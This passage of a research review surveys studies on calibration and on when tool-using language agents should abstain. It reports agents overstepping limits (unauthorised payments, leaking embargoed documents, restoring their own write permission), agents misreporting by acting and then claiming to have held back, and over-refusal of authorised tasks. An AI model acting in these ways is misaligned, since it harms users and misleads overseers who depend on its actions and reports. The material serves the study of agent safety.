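They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six unseen tasks. RL-ARC had an average ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 in their own run of RLCR and 0.50 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% for RLCR and 47.6% for ordinary training. But both calibration methods had an AUROC of only 0.54, and RL-ARC's Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always reporting 50% confidence would get. RL-ARC did better on the newer Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.66 and 0.26 for RLCR.

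The extra penalties also change which confidence earns the most. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the best report for an answer with probability p of being right is

q = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

which is 0.4 when p = 0.5. This bias towards low confidence could help on tasks where a model would otherwise be overconfident, but it would make underconfidence worse on a task like CommonsenseQA.

The bias can't explain the whole improvement. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, the ECE was 0.15, even though that penalty alone doesn't change the best value of q. Perhaps training that lowers a model's confidence in its reasoning tends to lower its confidence in its answers as well.

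### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward abstention without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows results for Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

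| Reward r | Answer if p is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With r = 0.3, the model gave 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, but also about 20 fewer right ones. Its choice of when to abstain was better than random, since the untrained model would have got about 39% right and 19% wrong if it had declined the same share of questions at random. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns nothing, the net score rises only from 35 to about 38 per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, it rises from −30 to 17. These figures are rough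 because the test set had only about 100 questions.

A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, was right on only about 47% of questions before training, and it abstained on every question when trained with r = 0.3. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best strategy is to decline every question when its overall accuracy is below the threshold. But with r = 0, Granite still answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right, so it had some information about which answers were right that it didn't use after training with the higher reward.

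Rewarding abstention also trains a model to judge only whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below one threshold, not what that chance is. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. When they then made it answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on unseen tasks, much worse than RLCR's.

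Reinforcement learning can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training. Before training, Granite responded "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. After training with r = −0.25, it never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. For another version, Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of a set of example answers with "I don't know" and trained the model to imitate the set before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. It gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems than the version that never abstained, but also 31 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

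## Tool-using language agents that should not act

When a language model answers a question it should have declined, the reader may still catch the error. An agent that uses tools can delete a file or send a payment before anyone notices the mistake, and it may have to use some of its tools before it can discover a reason to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 language models could tell when not to act. Each task came in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one that it shouldn't. The best model handled both versions correctly 59.5% of the time.

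### Cancelling the flight first

Suppose a user tells a travel-booking agent to cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should look for a suitable seat before it cancels anything. Liu and colleagues saw leading models cancel the flight first, find no suitable alternative, and then report that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight. When the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction.

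The final message in such a case can be accurate. If the agent is scored only on that message, it might get credit for recognising the problem even though it did so one step too late.

### How the pairs work

Many tests of agents score only whether the task gets done. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that some graders for web agents therefore give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Inaction can also score too well. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, higher than GPT-4o.

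AgentAbstain avoids both problems with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the instruction, the data or the tools, which gives the agent a reason not to act. The agent passes the pair only if it acts in the original version and abstains in the changed one. An agent that always acts or always abstains therefore scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

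The table lists the eight reasons to abstain, with the share of pairs that the 17 models passed on average.

| Reason to abstain | Example | When the agent can notice | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record" to an address, without saying which patient | Before using tools | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | Before using tools | 39% |
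| Conflicting demands | Book a flight out of Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | Before using tools | 33% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company's chat channel | Before using tools | 36% |
| Missing tool | Send a chat message with tools that only handle email | Before using tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error and nothing can replace it | While using tools | 56% |
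| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | While using tools | 28% |
| Emerging risk | Files in a folder the user wants cleaned up carry a "do not delete" label | While using tools | 55% |

Some of these judgements are debatable. A traveller who is only passing through Paris could want the flight in the example, and a user may have good reasons to publish a salary. Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments, but three human annotators each accepted between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the tasks, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful person would come.

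If a task asks for a change, such as sending an email, the agent passes only if it does not use the tool that makes the change and its final message declines or asks for clarification. A program checks the tool use, and another language model judges the message. If the task asks only for a report, only the message counts. Halting without an explanation is a failure because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. If silent halts counted as abstaining, the best score would be 74.7%.

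### Better at acting than at abstaining

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of the tasks where they should have abstained. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained more accurately than it acted, with 79.0% against 76.5%. It passed 59.4% of pairs, a statistical tie with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 59.5%.

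These scores date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since replaced the leading models. The scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. With different software, Opus 4.7 abstained correctly far more often (92.2%) and acted correctly somewhat less often (69.5%), so it passed 64.1% of pairs. Each model attempted each task once, so the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points.

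Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model that can do a task is more likely to notice when it shouldn't. For each model, they calculated the correlation between passing the original version of a pair and passing the changed one. Across models, the correlation averaged −0.10 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.02. They conclude that abstaining is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so improving that ability alone will not close the gap.

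But a general readiness to act would help a model on the original tasks and hurt it on the changed ones, which could hide a real improvement in judgement. A method from signal detection theory separates the two. Let h be the share of changed tasks on which the model abstains, f the share of original tasks on which it abstains, and z(p) the point on a standard normal curve with a share p below it. Then

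discrimination d′ = z(h) − z(f)

bias towards acting c = −½ · (z(h) + z(f))

A model that abstains on 84% of the changed tasks and 16% of the originals has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. A second model that abstains on 50% of the changed tasks and 2.3% of the originals also has d′ = 2, but its c is 1. The second model separates the two kinds of task equally well but needs stronger evidence before it abstains.

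On this measure, Opus 4.7 (d′ = 1.73) is no better at telling the versions apart than GPT-5.5 (1.78), but it is more willing to abstain, with a bias of 0.01 against 0.47. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.39 to 1.78, even though accuracy on the changed tasks fell from 70% to 61%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the best discrimination, and GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, had the worst. Stronger models may therefore be improving at telling the versions apart more than the pass rates suggest, while some developers' training also makes them readier to act.

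### Seeing the reason and going ahead anyway

Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more certain before taking an action that could do more harm. The models showed no sign of this, correctly abstaining on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that required only a report. Some of the changes were easy to undo, but a cautious agent should still have correctly abstained more often where its mistakes had lasting effects.

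The agents often had the information they needed to decide to abstain. When the reason to abstain appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures. GPT-5.4 read out a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made an unauthorised transfer of $500. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

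The CoinRun agent seems to have missed the coin because its features did not include it. The language agent had read the warning and sometimes repeated it, so a better detector would have prevented these failures only if it also controlled what the agent did next.

In 2.6% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of failure because it falsely reassures the user. GPT-5.1 did this much more often, in about 10% of its runs on tasks that would have changed something.

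### Stopping late

An agent that eventually gives up may already have taken many pointless or harmful steps. Luo, Wen and Wang measured this delay in *Agentic Abstention*, using more than 28,000 instructions that covered online shopping, work in a computer terminal, and questions from AbstentionBench that the agent could investigate by searching. Some tasks were impossible for reasons the agent could discover only by looking, such as the shop not stocking the item.

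In the shopping tasks, the strongest ordinary agent eventually abstained on 83.2% of the impossible requests, but abstained promptly on only 26.7%. Larger models improved more at abstaining eventually than at abstaining promptly.

Luo and colleagues then improved the agent without retraining it. In their method, CONVOLVE, a language model reviews 20 recorded attempts, identifies the evidence that should have made the agent stop, and condenses the lessons into a short list of rules that is added to the agent's instructions. Timely abstention rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and eventual abstention to 100%. Rules derived from a smaller model's attempts also helped larger models.

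The gain suggests that the agents could already interpret much of the evidence but lacked a clear rule for when to stop. However, an agent that refused every request would also abstain on 100% of the impossible ones, so these figures need to be read alongside the rate of unnecessary refusals. The rules also came from the simulated shop where the agent was tested, and a rule about missing products may not help when a file is missing.

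### Tasks with a necessary tool removed

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically made existing tasks impossible. They ran three models on the tasks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that about 95% of a sample could not be completed with the remaining tools.

The instructions told each model to decide whether the task was feasible before starting, which should have made the test easier. GPT-5.5 still attempted 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B attempted 73.9%, averaged over four sets of tasks. Attempting these tasks used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as stopping early. Larger Qwen3.5 models tended to attempt fewer of them, but the largest Llama 3.1 model attempted more than the next largest.

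Splitting the work between two models greatly reduced how often agents went ahead with impossible tasks. One model, the planner, worked out which capabilities the task required, and the other carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when working alone, but only 2.6% when it was the planner for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required capabilities reveals a missing tool before the agent starts. However, the rate covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that was too quick to call tasks impossible would also lower it.

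Going ahead with a task instead of stopping was not always a mistake. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model seemed to have completed an impossible task, and in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public tests. Some tasks may also have been easy enough to do without a tool, so they weren't impossible for that model. It is unclear how often this happened, because the paper's counts of "correct" completions equal its counts of all failures to stop.

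### Compliance bias and unnecessary refusals

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use "compliance bias" to mean an agent's incentive to proceed when it lacks the information, evidence or permission to do so safely. They trace it to training on human preferences for confident responses, tests that reward only completed tasks, and business measures such as turns per task, which make an agent look worse whenever it asks a question.

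Their remedy is "informed abstention". The agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it. They distinguish three reasons to pause:

- In a specification gap, the action lacks a required detail. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm something it relies on, such as whether its last command worked. It should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
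- In an authority gap, the action would create a commitment or have a large effect that the user hasn't approved. The agent should state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval.

The organisation that uses the agent should decide which actions need approval, rather than leave that decision to the model. This would also settle cases such as the salary announcement, where whether a pause is reasonable depends on the organisation's rules.

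Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server maintenance. The agent should have paused in 120 of them. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything the agent needed and given explicit permission. Seven models worked without a policy on pausing, with a policy in their instructions, or with separate software that checked each tool call before it took effect. The table shows results for five of the models. The number before each slash is the share of hazardous tasks that were stopped, and the number after it is the share of authorised tasks that were completed.

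| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Check before each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The instructions made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 tasks that the user had already authorised. This is over-refusal, the opposite error to acting when one shouldn't. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite two sets of harmless requests, OR-Bench and XSTest, that test chatbots for it. Some of these requests superficially resemble dangerous ones, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program resembles one about violence. Such tests don't measure how often a model goes ahead when it should refuse. A test made up only of impossible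 tasks measures only that error.

The separate check did better than the instructions on both measures for most models, but not for Llama, which completed fewer authorised tasks with the check than without any policy. The check confirms that every required detail is present, so an agent that invents an employee number could still pass that part. The check relies on another language model to judge whether the user has given permission, and that model can also be wrong.

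Making this guard model stricter stops more unauthorised actions but interrupts more legitimate ones. The experiment didn't vary the guard's strictness, so it doesn't show how steep the trade-off is. As with novelty detectors, most interruptions will be unnecessary if hazardous tasks are rare. Hazardous tasks outnumbered authorised ones five to one in this test, but suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 tasks are hazardous. At GPT-4o's rates, the check would stop 9 of them and interrupt about 82 of the 990 legitimate tasks. Compared with an agent that never pauses, this is worthwhile if the harm prevented by one stop outweighs about nine unnecessary interruptions, as it easily would for a deleted database but probably not for a badly worded calendar entry.

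### Missing information and novelty

Most of these tasks test whether an agent notices missing information, not whether it recognizes a new situation. If a crate hides the signal lamp, the warehouse cart lacks information, but it may have met hidden lamps many times in training and learned to call the operator. If the lamp is amber, the cart can see it, but nothing in training showed what amber means.

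"Clean up my Gmail" is an ordinary request, like the hidden lamp example, and a model has probably read many discussions of vague instructions. An agent could learn to ask for clarification on all such requests and still act confidently in a situation unlike anything in its training. Broken tools and unexpected warnings are less familiar, but models have probably read about many of those too. A good score on AgentAbstain would therefore be weak evidence that an agent recognises unfamiliar situations.

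### When a successful strategy stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents on changes that broke the assumptions behind a working strategy. The agents worked in a computer terminal, where a strategy may rely on a folder being writable or on a particular version of a program. The researchers built the tasks as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 solves an existing task several times, and a language model lists what the successful attempts assumed about the computer.
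2. A language model changes the computer so that one of these assumptions no longer holds. The instruction and the test for success stay the same, and the instruction doesn't mention the change.
3. The new task is kept only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once.

All seven models did worse after the changes. Their average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

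When the instruction described the change, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average in the first set, so they had most of the skills the new situation required. But models also failed after noticing the change. According to a language model that read the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something had changed in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

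Many changes of this kind also produce an error message, as when a program tries to write to a read-only folder. Driving a cart through an amber lamp, however, may produce no warning until the cart hits someone. The recognition rate could be much lower for changes that cause harm without an error.

Training on changed tasks helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeed on new ones. When Singh and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks, its success rate on new changed tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. Replacing half of those training tasks with changed versions of the other half brought the rate to 29.5%, with no loss on ordinary tasks. Having the model also label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised it to 37.9%. On changed tasks from a harder set, however, replacing half of the training tasks raised success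 only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

This training rewards adapting rather than abstaining, because every changed task has a solution and an agent that stops to ask for help fails. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds its working folder read-only, restores its own write permission and finishes the task. If an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the agent should have asked first. Such training could therefore make an agent better at coping with unfamiliar conditions but less likely to stop when it meets them.
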